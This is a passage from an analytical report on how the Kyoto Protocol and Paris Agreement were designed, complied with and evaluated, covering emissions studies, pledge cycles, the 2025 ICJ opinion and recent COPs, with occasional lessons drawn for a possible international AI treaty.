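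Each party then had to decide whether to accept the amendment. The protocol repeats the convention's quick procedure for changing annexes, but the negotiators had excluded the list of targets from it. New targets needed the written consent of each country concerned and took effect only 90 days after three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of 192, had accepted them. Most parties were developing countries without a target, so the amendment depended on governments that had little reason to hurry.

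The Doha Amendment reached its ratification threshold in October 2020 and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed. Its effect on emissions therefore depended on what governments had done voluntarily. Japan and Russia, which both had targets in the first period, did not ratify it.

The problem was the rule for renewing targets more than the use of a protocol. The negotiators listed targets for a single period and treated every later set as a treaty amendment, so the whole membership had to repeat ratification, the slowest step, every few years. The secretariat's 1996 survey had described an alternative in the Montreal Protocol, which allows existing limits to be tightened by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries.

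### Compliance with the first targets

Final figures for the first period became available at the end of 2015. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) used them to compare each country's emissions and unit purchases with its allowance. They counted 36 countries that took part fully, excluding the United States and Canada, which had withdrawn. Twenty-seven kept their own emissions within their targets, and the other nine emitted more but bought enough units to comply.

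The nine countries that exceeded their targets were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Together they did so by only about 1 per cent of the average annual emissions under the cap, according to Cision's press release *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance*. Compliance also cost less than many experts had expected. The research network Climate Strategies put the EU's cost at less than 0.1 per cent of GDP, between a tenth and a quarter of earlier estimates.

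But full compliance is weak evidence of effort when some of the targets were easy to meet. As a group, the countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", the spare allowance that formerly communist countries had because their economies had shrunk. The rules for counting forests and land use accounted for another 0.4 billion. The group would still have complied if only one of these had been removed, but together they are slightly larger than the whole surplus. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes smaller.

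### Whether the targets reduced emissions

To measure the protocol's effect, researchers have to estimate what countries would have emitted without it. Their estimates of the effect range from a cut of about 7 per cent to no cut at all, largely because they use different comparison countries.

Aichele and Felbermayr compared 40 countries, with and without targets, before and after most of them ratified in 2002. Between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007, emissions grew by an average of 4 per cent in countries with targets and 20 per cent in the others. This gap could exaggerate the protocol's effect, because a government that already expects low emissions has less reason to refuse a target. The economists therefore used factors that would predict whether a country accepted a target but should not themselves affect emissions, mainly membership of the International Criminal Court, along with past population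 growth. They estimated by this method that targets reduced domestic carbon dioxide emissions by about 7 per cent.

Aichele and Felbermayr then calculated each country's carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making the goods it imports and excludes those from making its exports. They found that the targets had not reduced footprints. The ratio of net carbon imports to domestic emissions had risen by about 17 percentage points. They conclude that production had moved to countries without targets, an effect called carbon leakage, and that the protocol had no detectable effect on global emissions.

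That conclusion is less secure than the finding about domestic emissions. China joined the World Trade Organization shortly before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports would have grown anyway. The economists tried to allow for this, and the result held when they left China out. But *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), their study of trade between pairs of countries, points to a smaller effect, in which targets raised carbon imports from countries without them by around 8 per cent. A summary on the economics site VoxEU estimates that the extra imports cancelled out about 40 per cent of the domestic savings, or 12 per cent if the savings were larger, which would leave most of the benefit intact.

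Almer and Winkler dispute even the cut in domestic emissions. Long before Kyoto, emissions had been growing faster in countries without targets than in countries with them, so a simple comparison credits the protocol with a difference that already existed. They instead compared each of 15 Western countries that had targets with a weighted mix of places that had none, chosen so that the mix's emissions matched the country's before ratification. They did this once using other countries and once using American states. If the protocol worked, the country's emissions should have fallen below those of the mix after ratification.

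None of the 15 countries had a lasting drop in emissions relative to its twin. The only statistically significant drop was in Belgium in 2005, and only in the comparison with American states. Several countries, including Finland, Norway and Spain, emitted significantly more than their twins in some years. The results were similar when the economists dated the protocol's start to 1997 or 2004 instead of the year of ratification. The method can detect a large change. When the economists applied it to the Soviet collapse, they found that Poland's emissions in 2000 were 42 percentage points below those of its American twin, measured against their 1989 level.

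An effect of 7 per cent would be much harder to detect. Even before ratification, the typical gap between a country and its American twin was about 7 per cent of the country's emissions. Some of the twins are also odd matches. Portugal's consists entirely of Nevada, and Germany's is mostly the District of Columbia. Leaving out Nevada and Delaware, the states the method relied on most, did not change the overall result. Imprecision also does not explain why the countries' emissions were, on average, higher than those of their twins.

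The formerly communist countries account for part of the disagreement. Almer and Winkler left them out because their emissions had fallen for reasons unrelated to Kyoto, and suspect that including them helped produce the 7 per cent estimate. One of Aichele and Felbermayr's own checks supports this suspicion. When Aichele and Felbermayr dropped all eight such countries from their sample, the targets no longer had a measurable effect on domestic emissions. But the smaller sample also made the estimate less precise, and the effect had survived when they dropped only Germany, Poland, Romania and Slovakia.

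The studies also cover different periods. Aichele and Felbermayr's data end in 2007, before the first year in which the targets applied, and Almer and Winkler's end in 2010. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used data up to 2012 and a newer version of the artificial-twin method to compare industrialised countries with an estimated "No-Kyoto" scenario. Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* reports that emissions in countries that ratified were about 7 per cent lower than in that scenario. Maamoun's study is the best evidence that the protocol reduced emissions, because it covers the whole target period and uses a method close to that of the main sceptics.

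Nguyen and colleagues also found that ratifying Kyoto reduced emissions, while the effect of the Doha Amendment was unclear. But they appear to count every country that ratified, including China, which had no target, so their result is weak evidence about whether binding targets work.

### Two readings of Kyoto

Critics regard Kyoto as a failure of binding targets. The United States, the largest developed emitter, stayed out, the easiest targets required no emission cuts, and production could move to countries without targets. Steve Rayner and Gwyn Prins, whom Almer and Winkler cite, argued that negotiators had copied Kyoto's design from treaties on ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons, and that Kyoto "was always the wrong tool for the nature of the job".

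Defenders reply that the targets worked for the countries that accepted them but covered too few countries. They can point to the EU's carbon market, which requires companies to hold permits for their emissions. Bayer and Aklin estimate in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2* (2020) that the market cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto. It is hard to know how much of this cut the EU would have made without the protocol, since it had favoured cuts from the start.

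The defenders' reading fits the evidence somewhat better, at least for domestic emissions. But coverage was narrow partly because the targets were binding. Developing countries agreed to the talks on condition that the targets would not apply to them, and the US Senate rejected binding limits that exempted those countries. Governments probably would not have agreed in 1997 to a treaty with the same targets and more members.

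Aichele and Felbermayr suggest either covering all the major economies or letting countries with targets tax the carbon in imports from countries without them. Both approaches have counterparts in AI. Few countries have frontier developers, so a protocol could cover them all with a handful of ratifications, but it could fail if even one refused. In that case, the others could restrict sales of models trained outside the protocol's rules. This would put commercial pressure on companies that want foreign customers, but it would not stop a government from building a model for its own use.

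## National pledges on a five-year cycle: the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement calls each party's climate plan a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The treaty requires each party to have a plan and report on it, but not to meet the plan's target. Governments turned to this system, known as pledge and review, after their attempt to extend Kyoto's negotiated targets broke down at Copenhagen in 2009.

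### Copenhagen and what followed

In 2005 governments began talks on what to do after Kyoto's first targets expired in 2012. One set of talks was about new Kyoto targets, and another, under the convention, was about long-term action by all parties, including the United States. According to *Paris Agreement* (Bodansky 2021), a legal history written for the UN, few countries were willing to accept new Kyoto targets. Efforts to cover more of the world's emissions therefore shifted to the talks under the convention, which were supposed to end in Copenhagen in December 2009.

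More than a hundred heads of state and government came to Copenhagen, but their negotiators had not settled who would accept limits or whether the limits would be binding. The United States would not accept binding targets unless China and other large developing countries did too, and those countries refused. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political deal, the Copenhagen Accord. It invited each country to choose its own target or list of actions and submit it. The COP never formally adopted the accord.

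The accord still drew pledges from the United States, China, India and Brazil, none of which had a binding target under Kyoto. This suggested that large emitters would make pledges if they could write their own. But some of the pledges were too vague for others to understand, and neither the accord nor the COP decisions that built on it a year later had legal force.

The EU and small island states wanted a treaty, and in Durban in 2011 they won a new round of talks. Governments could not agree on the legal form of the outcome, so they settled for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Unlike the Berlin Mandate, the Durban decision left the content open, required the result to apply to all parties, and did not mention the convention's lists of countries.

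In 2013 the parties began to refer to national "contributions" instead of "commitments", which left open whether these would be binding. In 2014 they agreed what information a contribution should contain, to avoid the vagueness of the Copenhagen pledges. More than 180 states had submitted contributions by the time the Paris conference opened in late 2015. Negotiators there could concentrate on the rules instead of bargaining over each country's target, as they had at Kyoto.

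### A treaty under the convention, but not a protocol

The Paris Agreement came out of a process that the convention's COP began in Durban. It works like a protocol and shares the convention's COP and secretariat, but the International Court of Justice pointed out in 2025 that it is not formally a protocol under Article 17 of the convention. The court found that this made no difference to how the treaties relate to each other, since both Kyoto and Paris spell out the convention's general duties.

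The American climate policy organisation C2ES (2021) records considerable debate over whether to call the outcome of the Paris talks a protocol, an agreement or an accord. "Protocol" would have reminded American senators of Kyoto. Some commentators also expected Paris to produce voluntary plans that would not amount to a treaty. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2015), a primer published on the law blog Opinio Juris, replied that a written agreement between states is a treaty if they intend international law to govern it.

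### What binds and what does not

Article 4 of UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, which deals with cutting emissions, contains duties, recommendations and statements of hope. The legal force of each sentence depends largely on its verb.

| Paragraph | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs | Binding |
| 2 | Parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" to achieve the aims of their NDCs | Binding as to effort, but not as to result |
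| 3 | Each new NDC "will represent a progression" and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition" | Disputed until 2025 |
| 4 | Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with economy-wide targets | Recommendation |
| 4 | Developing countries "are encouraged to move over time" towards such targets | Encouragement |
| 9 | Each party "shall communicate" an NDC every five years | Binding |

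A country that promises to cut its emissions by 40 per cent, passes serious laws to that end, and achieves only 30 per cent has not broken the Paris Agreement. It would be in breach if it submitted no plan, or submitted one and did nothing to carry it out. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes the duty to act on a plan as a binding obligation of conduct, which requires effort but not a particular outcome. Parties must also report on their progress every two years and undergo review by experts and other parties.

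Article 4 also makes some later COP decisions binding. Such decisions ordinarily have no legal force, but Article 4 requires parties to explain and account for their NDCs "in accordance with" the relevant ones. Bodansky concludes that the detailed rules for doing so, which the parties adopted in 2018, therefore bind every party even though no parliament ratified them. An AI treaty could use the same wording for technical matters, such as what a government must disclose about a safety test.

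### The US Senate and the last-day correction

In American constitutional law, a "treaty" is an agreement that needs the Senate's consent, a narrower meaning than the word has in international law. A president can accept some other international agreements alone, particularly if existing law gives the government the power to carry them out. Binding emission targets would have needed a new Senate vote, and by 2015 there was no prospect of winning one.

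The Paris Agreement therefore keeps national targets out of the treaty text. Each party's nationally determined contribution (NDC) goes into the secretariat's public registry instead. The remaining duties are mainly to plan, report and take part in review. They resemble the duties in the 1992 convention, which the US Senate had approved, so the Obama administration could present the agreement as a way to carry out that convention.

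The final draft, issued on 12 December 2015, nearly upset this arrangement because it said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by adopting economy-wide targets. American lawyers noticed the word, and the secretary of state, John Kerry, told the French hosts that the United States could not accept it. Earlier drafts had used "should", and the hosts treated "shall" as a drafting error. A secretariat official read out the correction in a list of minor ones, and the conference president, Laurent Fabius, declared the agreement adopted.

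Bodansky (2016) observes that the agreement has no enforcement machinery. He argues that governments still cared about the verb because they believed legal form mattered, and that this belief shaped the outcome. They were right in this case, because the verb affected whether the second-largest emitter could join.

President Obama accepted the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without a Senate vote, on the same day as China, and it entered into force two months later. This was less than eleven months after its adoption, compared with more than seven years for the Kyoto Protocol. But a president can easily leave an agreement that a predecessor joined without the Senate, and Donald Trump has since withdrawn the United States twice.

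An AI treaty built this way could bring in the United States quickly. For the same reason, it would have to be limited mostly to what American developers were already doing or what the government could already require under existing American law.

### One turn of the cycle: Brazil

The agreement's designers intended a regular sequence in which each party submits an NDC and reports on its progress, and reviewers examine the report. All parties then hold a "global stocktake" of their collective progress, and each writes a new NDC in light of the result.

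In its first NDC, drawn up in 2015, Brazil promised to cut its emissions to 37 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and indicated a cut of 43 per cent by 2030. The 2030 target allowed emissions of about 1.2 billion tonnes a year. Brazil confirmed both percentages in 2020, but by then its official estimate of 2005 emissions had risen from about 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion. A 43 per cent cut therefore allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030, a third more than before.

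Article 4 says that each NDC will go further than the last, but no body had the power to reject Brazil's NDC. After a partial correction in 2022 and a change of president, Brazil raised its 2030 cut to 53 per cent in late 2023. With a newer estimate of 2005 emissions, this returned the target to its original level of about 1.2 billion tonnes, set eight years earlier.

When the first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023, the parties concluded that they were not collectively on track to meet the agreement's goals. They recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global emissions to fall by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019. According to the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), they encouraged one another to submit plans for 2035 that covered every sector and every greenhouse gas and were in line with that limit. But a stocktake assesses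 only collective progress, so it did not set a target for Brazil.

In November 2024 Brazil submitted its new NDC, which promised to cut emissions by 59 to 67 per cent from the 2005 level by 2035, to between 850 million and 1.05 billion tonnes. Even the weaker end would put emissions below the 2030 target, so the plan counts as a progression. The research group Climate Action Tracker nonetheless judged it incompatible with a 1.5°C pathway, as Dunne (2025) reports in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*.

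Brazil submitted its first progress report under the Paris rules in December 2024, a month after its new plan. The first reports were not due until the end of that year, twelve months after the stocktake they were supposed to inform. That stocktake had to rely on reports made under older rules, and the next one, in 2028, will be the first to use the new reports.

A revised baseline weakened Brazil's pledge even though emissions have a common unit. Pledges on AI would be easier to dilute unless governments first agreed on what to measure. For example, a promise to test frontier models "thoroughly" could mean less each time a government renewed it.

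### Who submitted a plan for 2035

The deadline for the 2035 plans was 10 February 2025. Only 13 of the 195 parties met it, according to Dunne, and those that missed it produced 83 per cent of global emissions. The 13 included Brazil, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the United States, which had submitted its plan shortly before Trump returned to office. EU officials said their lengthy legislative process made the date "basically impossible" to meet. In the previous round, only five countries had met the deadline of February 2020.

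Most parties eventually submitted a plan. UNDP, the UN's development agency, counted 128 plans by the end of 2025, including 53 submitted in November, around the time of the COP30 summit in Brazil. Argentina and India were the only members of the G20 group of large economies that had not yet submitted one. By 18 November 2026 the total had reached 167, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a proposed summary decision for COP31 in Antalya, Turkey.

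The number of plans has grown, but they cover a smaller share of global emissions. UNDP's 128 plans represented about 78 per cent of emissions. A UN report of October 2026 covered 154 plans but only 71 per cent of emissions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The share probably fell because the later report left out the United States, whose withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

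Submitting a plan every five years is among the agreement's firmest duties, yet more than nine in ten parties missed the deadline without penalty. The rush of submissions in November 2025 suggests that the approaching summit motivated governments more than the legal deadline did. A climate plan that arrives a year late can still be useful, but a year's delay would do more harm to an AI agreement, because the models a government had planned for might no longer be the most capable ones.

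### Why ambition is supposed to rise

The negotiators at Paris knew that the first plans were too weak, and the COP acknowledged this in the decision that adopted the agreement. They relied on later rounds to close the gap, for three reasons. Reports and reviews would show governments that others were acting, so they would worry less about being undercut. Clean technology would become cheaper as more countries used it, so a target that looked too costly in 2015 might look affordable in 2025. And a fixed date for new plans would expose governments that lagged to pressure from other governments and from their own citizens. Bodansky describes the aim as recreating, every five years, the political moment that had drawn stronger promises from governments before Paris.

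The same reasoning led negotiators to leave the targets non-binding. In *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, Bodansky argues that a binding target may signal more commitment but can also lead states to stay out or promise less. Research has not settled which effect is larger. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* finds that studies comparing binding and non-binding duties have been inconclusive, and that few have looked at non-binding duties inside a binding treaty.

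The main objection is that nothing in this cycle forces governments to strengthen their pledges. A government that ignores the pressure can submit a weak plan, and the others cannot make it submit a better one. The plans for 2035 support this objection. IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) found that the new plans would not cut emissions any faster each year than the plans for 2030. PBL's *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), a Dutch analysis, judged only five of the plans it assessed to be in line with any of the 1.5°C pathways it considered.

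Governments may also lower or delay their pledges when they see others retreat. Dunne cites unnamed Indian officials who said India's plan would reflect its disappointment with the money rich countries had offered at COP29 in 2024. Australia delayed its plan partly because it was unsure what the American election would mean.

The parties have also had difficulty tightening the rules. At COP31 in November 2026, they failed to agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain and postponed the subject to the next session (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya Pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*).

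Defenders of the agreement judge it over a longer period. *What the Paris Agreement Was Built to Do* (Cogswell, 2026) points out that projected warming has fallen from more than 4°C to less than 3°C since the agreement was adopted, although how much of that is due to the agreement is a separate question. One poor round, in a period of wars and trade disputes and with the United States leaving, does not prove that later rounds will fail, but it does show that the cycle depends on political conditions that the treaty cannot create.

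The argument from falling costs may not apply to AI. Solar panels and batteries became cheaper as countries bought more of them, so cutting emissions required less sacrifice in each round of pledges. Restraint in AI could instead become harder, because a country gives up more by delaying a more capable model. Cheaper methods of testing and securing models would help, but governments would probably have to fund their development. A five-year cycle would also be far too long for a technology that changes so quickly.

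### The International Court of Justice and the duty behind an NDC

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' duties concerning climate change, which the General Assembly had requested. The judges unanimously rejected some governments' argument that the content of an NDC was entirely for each party to decide.

The court began with the duty to prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC. It held that a party does not fulfil this duty by filing a document as a formality, and that the plan's content matters too. Under Article 4, each plan "will" go further than the last and reflect the party's highest possible ambition. Bodansky had classed this sentence in 2021 as an expectation, weaker than a legal duty, but the court read "will" as prescriptive. It reasoned that the duties to explain and account for NDCs would be meaningless if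 parties could put whatever they liked in them.

It then set a legal standard of care called due diligence. Because climate change is a serious threat, the standard is "stringent", and each party must do its utmost to ensure that its plan reflects its highest possible ambition. How much that requires depends on the party's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. Together, the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which the court identified as the agreement's primary temperature goal based on later decisions by the parties.

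The same standard applies to carrying out a plan. A party must make its best efforts to reach its target and adopt measures reasonably capable of reaching it, but it does not have to guarantee success. These measures may include laws and enforcement, and they extend to the activities of private companies.

Under the opinion, a party must submit an NDC, be able to defend its level of ambition, and make a real attempt to carry it out, so it is no longer accurate to call NDCs simply voluntary. A party is still free to miss its target if it has tried hard enough. But a government with a weak plan can no longer reply that the treaty leaves the number to its discretion, and its critics can cite a legal standard against it.

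It is harder to say who could enforce that standard. The opinion is not legally binding, although Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* emphasises its legal, political and moral weight. The court also did not specify any particular country's highest possible ambition. Its test for the combined plans does not divide the effort among the parties, so each can blame the others when the total falls short. Most parties submitted their 2035 plans after the opinion, yet Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) found that the round had not meaningfully improved the outlook for warming.

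The court's approach is attractive for AI because private companies build most frontier models, and a duty of due diligence would require governments to supervise them. It may also make such a duty harder to negotiate. The court turned a sentence that many governments considered soft into a demanding legal standard, so countries with frontier developers may insist on a clause that expressly lets them decide what their pledges contain.

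## What the climate treaties achieved and failed to achieve

Since governments began negotiating the climate convention, global emissions have risen by more than half. They have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement, and scientists now expect roughly one degree less warming by 2100 than they did in 2015. It is much harder to tell how much of that improvement the treaties caused.

### Emissions since 1990

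The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares the emissions expected under governments' policies and pledges with the level needed to meet the Paris temperature goals. According to the 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, give or take 5.5 billion. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year since. Those rates imply emissions of about 35 billion tonnes in 1990 and 54 billion in 2015. The IPCC's 2022 assessment, based on older data, put the 1990 figure nearer 38 billion.

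Emissions trends differ widely between countries. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. EU emissions in 2025 were 35.6 per cent below the 1990 level, according to European Commission data in Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026). Emissions in China and India barely changed that year, and the United States had the largest increase of any country.

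It is too early to say that global emissions have peaked. UNEP's total for 2025 was about 0.1 billion tonnes lower than for 2024, far less than the margin of error. Emissions from fossil fuels rose, but emissions from land use fell by about 0.5 billion tonnes, partly because there were fewer wildfires. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by around 0.4 per cent in 2026, because the conflict with Iran, rather than any climate treaty, has reduced oil use.

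### How scientists project warming

A figure such as "2.8°C by 2100" depends on several assumptions. In UNEP's method, as Tandon and Keating describe it in *UNEP* (2025), modellers first estimate global emissions up to 2035 in different scenarios. One assumes that governments carry out only the policies they have already adopted. Another adds the NDCs that do not depend on foreign help, and a third adds those that do. The modellers then extend each path to 2100, usually assuming that governments keep making a similar effort.

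They feed these emissions into FaIR, a simple climate model that imitates much larger ones and is quick enough to run many times. The runs differ because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. UNEP's headline figure is the level that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below, so there is about a one-in-three chance that warming would exceed it.

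The UNEP figures for 2026 in the table come from Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. Climate Action Tracker makes its own projections with a different method, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

| Assumption | Warming by 2100 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Policies in force when governments adopted the Paris Agreement | Just below 4°C | UNEP 2025, in Tandon and Keating |
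| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | UNEP 2026, in Hürriyet Daily News |
| Governments deliver their NDCs in full | 2.6°C | UNEP 2026, in Hürriyet Daily News |
| Governments also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1°C | Climate Action Tracker |
| Governments meet every target they have announced | 1.9°C | Climate Action Tracker |

The lowest warming projections assume that countries will keep their mid-century promises, which present governments will not have to carry out. Climate Action Tracker's range for warming under current policies is also wide, from 2.2°C to 3.4°C.

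Projections can also change when policies do not. In 2025 UNEP lowered its estimate of warming if the NDCs are fully delivered by 0.3°C, to between 2.3°C and 2.5°C. According to the abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), a third of that drop came from changes in method. The American withdrawal was expected to cancel another third. A year later, the estimate had risen to 2.6°C. Climate Action Tracker finds that the outlook has essentially stalled for five years.

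Estimates of how much projected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement depend on the starting point. UNEP's abstract gives an earlier projection of 3°C to 3.5°C, which matches what UNEP expected in 2015 if governments carried out their first pledges. The higher figure of almost 4°C is based on the policies then in force. Projected warming has fallen by a little over 1°C since 2015 when current policies are compared with the policies of that time, and by between 0.4°C and 0.9°C when pledges are compared.

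### The 1.5°C goal

The world has warmed by around 1.4°C, according to Argus Media. UNEP concluded in October 2026 that governments had lost the chance to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot (a temporary rise of less than 0.1°C above the limit). In the most favourable scenario UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

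That scenario requires emissions to fall 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035. Full delivery of the new NDCs would reduce them by 11 to 15 per cent. The scenario also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century, and UNEP is uncertain whether that is feasible.

UNEP measures the 2035 "emissions gap" against this new scenario and puts it at 16 billion tonnes. Against the previous report's scenario, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The gap is smaller because the new benchmark is less demanding, not because governments have caught up.

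The goal remains in force. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, told journalists that the world now had to approach it "from above" (Al-Monitor, 2026). An AI convention might have no equivalent of a temporary overshoot, because developers cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Missing a deadline could therefore do permanent harm.

### What COP30 and COP31 decided

At COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries called for a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels. Other governments objected, and the final decision did not mention one. Brazil promised to draw up a roadmap outside the formal negotiations. The parties did call for efforts to triple finance for adaptation by 2035 and agreed to create a mechanism to support workers and communities affected by the move to clean energy.

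COP31, held in Antalya a year later, ran two days late and became the longest COP yet, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed an "Antalya pact" that did not clearly refer to reducing fossil fuel use or increasing climate finance. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. The parties also failed to settle a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation.

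Accounts differ on who caused the breakdown. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries, blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that a small group first blocked language on fossil fuels, and a larger group then refused a text without it.

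The conference presidency said the parties did agree on 36 other agenda items (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). Most of these agreements were limited or procedural. One moved the Adaptation Fund, which dates from the Kyoto Protocol, fully under the Paris Agreement. The parties could not agree on how to reform their own decision-making, so that item automatically moved to the next session's agenda.

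Some governments made progress in smaller groups. About 80 countries signed a pledge that electricity should supply 35 per cent of the energy the world's consumers use by 2035. The COP gave them a place to organise, but the pledge does not bind the countries that had blocked stronger decisions, whose emissions often matter most.

### The promise of money

At Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries reduce emissions and adapt. According to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013–2022* (2024), they reached $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. They first met the goal in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion.

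This total includes private investment that public money helped to attract. It also counts loans at their full value, although developing countries have to repay them. Loans made up more than two-thirds of the public finance in 2022. Oxfam counted only grants and the value of better-than-market loan terms, and put the real support that year at no more than $35 billion. The parties had never agreed on a precise definition of climate finance, so donors and recipients could disagree about whether the same payments kept the promise.

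At COP29 in Baku in 2024, the parties set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called on "all actors" to raise $1.3 trillion a year from public and private sources, but did not say who should provide how much. India objected to the deal moments after the conference president had declared it adopted. Finance would have to grow by about 7.6 per cent a year from its 2022 level to reach $300 billion by 2035. The goal is not adjusted for inflation, so it will be worth less in 2035 than when governments agreed to it.

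Finance affects emissions because many developing countries make part of their NDC conditional on receiving it. It also affects trust, because countries that waited two extra years for the first promise to be kept had less reason to offer stronger targets in exchange for a second. Supporters of an AI convention sometimes propose giving poorer countries computing power or access to models in return for joining. To avoid a similar dispute, negotiators would need to define at the start what counts as a contribution and who owes it.

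### Separating the treaties from other causes

Researchers usually measure a policy's effect by comparing places that have it with similar places that do not. They could try this with Kyoto because only some countries had targets, but their results conflicted. The convention and the Paris Agreement cover almost every country, so there is no comparison group. Researchers have instead studied individual ways the treaties might affect emissions, such as through national laws, investors' expectations and the price of clean technology.

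National climate laws provide some of the best evidence. *Reduction in carbon emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) examines how emissions in 133 countries changed between 1999 and 2016 as each country passed more climate laws, allowing for its economic conditions and for worldwide trends. Each new law reduced carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78 per cent over the first three years and by 1.79 per cent in the longer term. The paper estimates that the laws together avoided 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2016.

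A weakness of this design is that emissions might have fallen anyway in countries that pass many laws. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Stechemesser and colleagues instead searched for sudden drops in emissions in 41 countries, relative to other countries, and then checked whether a government had introduced a policy at about that time. Among 1,500 policies, they found only 63 cases linked to a large drop, with a combined reduction of 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Most of these cases involved several policies working together.

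The two results are compatible, because a search for sudden breaks will miss a law that reduces emissions a little each year, and an average over all laws can hide the many that have no effect. Together, the studies suggest that climate laws have reduced emissions, though a typical law has reduced them only slightly.

It is harder to show that the treaties led to the laws. *The political economy of passing climate change legislation* (Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins, 2015) found that countries were much more likely to pass a climate law if others had already done so. The treaties' regular meetings and published plans are supposed to have this kind of influence, but governments can also copy one another without a treaty, and the study cannot fully separate the treaties' effect from that copying.

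*Blind to carbon risk?* (Monasterolo and de Angelis, 2020) compared stock market indices before and after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Afterwards, investors treated low-carbon indices as less risky but reacted only mildly to most carbon-intensive ones. Fossil fuel shares should have suffered more if investors had expected governments to enforce the temperature goal. The result suggests that the agreement made clean investment look safer without convincing investors that coal and oil companies would soon lose much of their business.

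Cheap solar power is the main rival explanation for the improved outlook. According to UNEP, wind and solar have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of Paris. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) broke down the fall in solar panel prices between 1980 and 2012 into technical causes, such as higher efficiency, cheaper materials and larger factories, and examined what drove each one. They attributed about 60 per cent of the decline to government policies that expanded the market.

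The most important of those policies were national. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China later supported the factories that supplied the world with solar panels. Germany had a Kyoto target and wanted to reduce emissions, so the climate regime may have contributed. But Germany also wanted to replace nuclear power, and China's support for its manufacturers was industrial policy that it might have pursued anyway. Much of the fall in price also came before Kyoto entered into force.

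Part of the improvement in the projections came from earlier forecasts that had been too high. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2021) compared the IPCC's scenarios without new climate policies to actual outcomes from 2005 onward. Incomes had grown more slowly than the scenarios assumed, so emissions had too. A projection can therefore improve because people are poorer than expected, and climate policy should not be credited for that improvement.

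No study adds these causes up, and a simple sum would not work because they depend on one another. Cheap panels made it easier for governments to promise larger cuts, and those promises brought manufacturers more customers. The treaties probably led governments to adopt laws and targets sooner than they would have on their own, and they created the common reporting that makes the comparisons above possible. The technology that made many of the targets affordable did not come from the treaties.

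### An experiment on pledge and review

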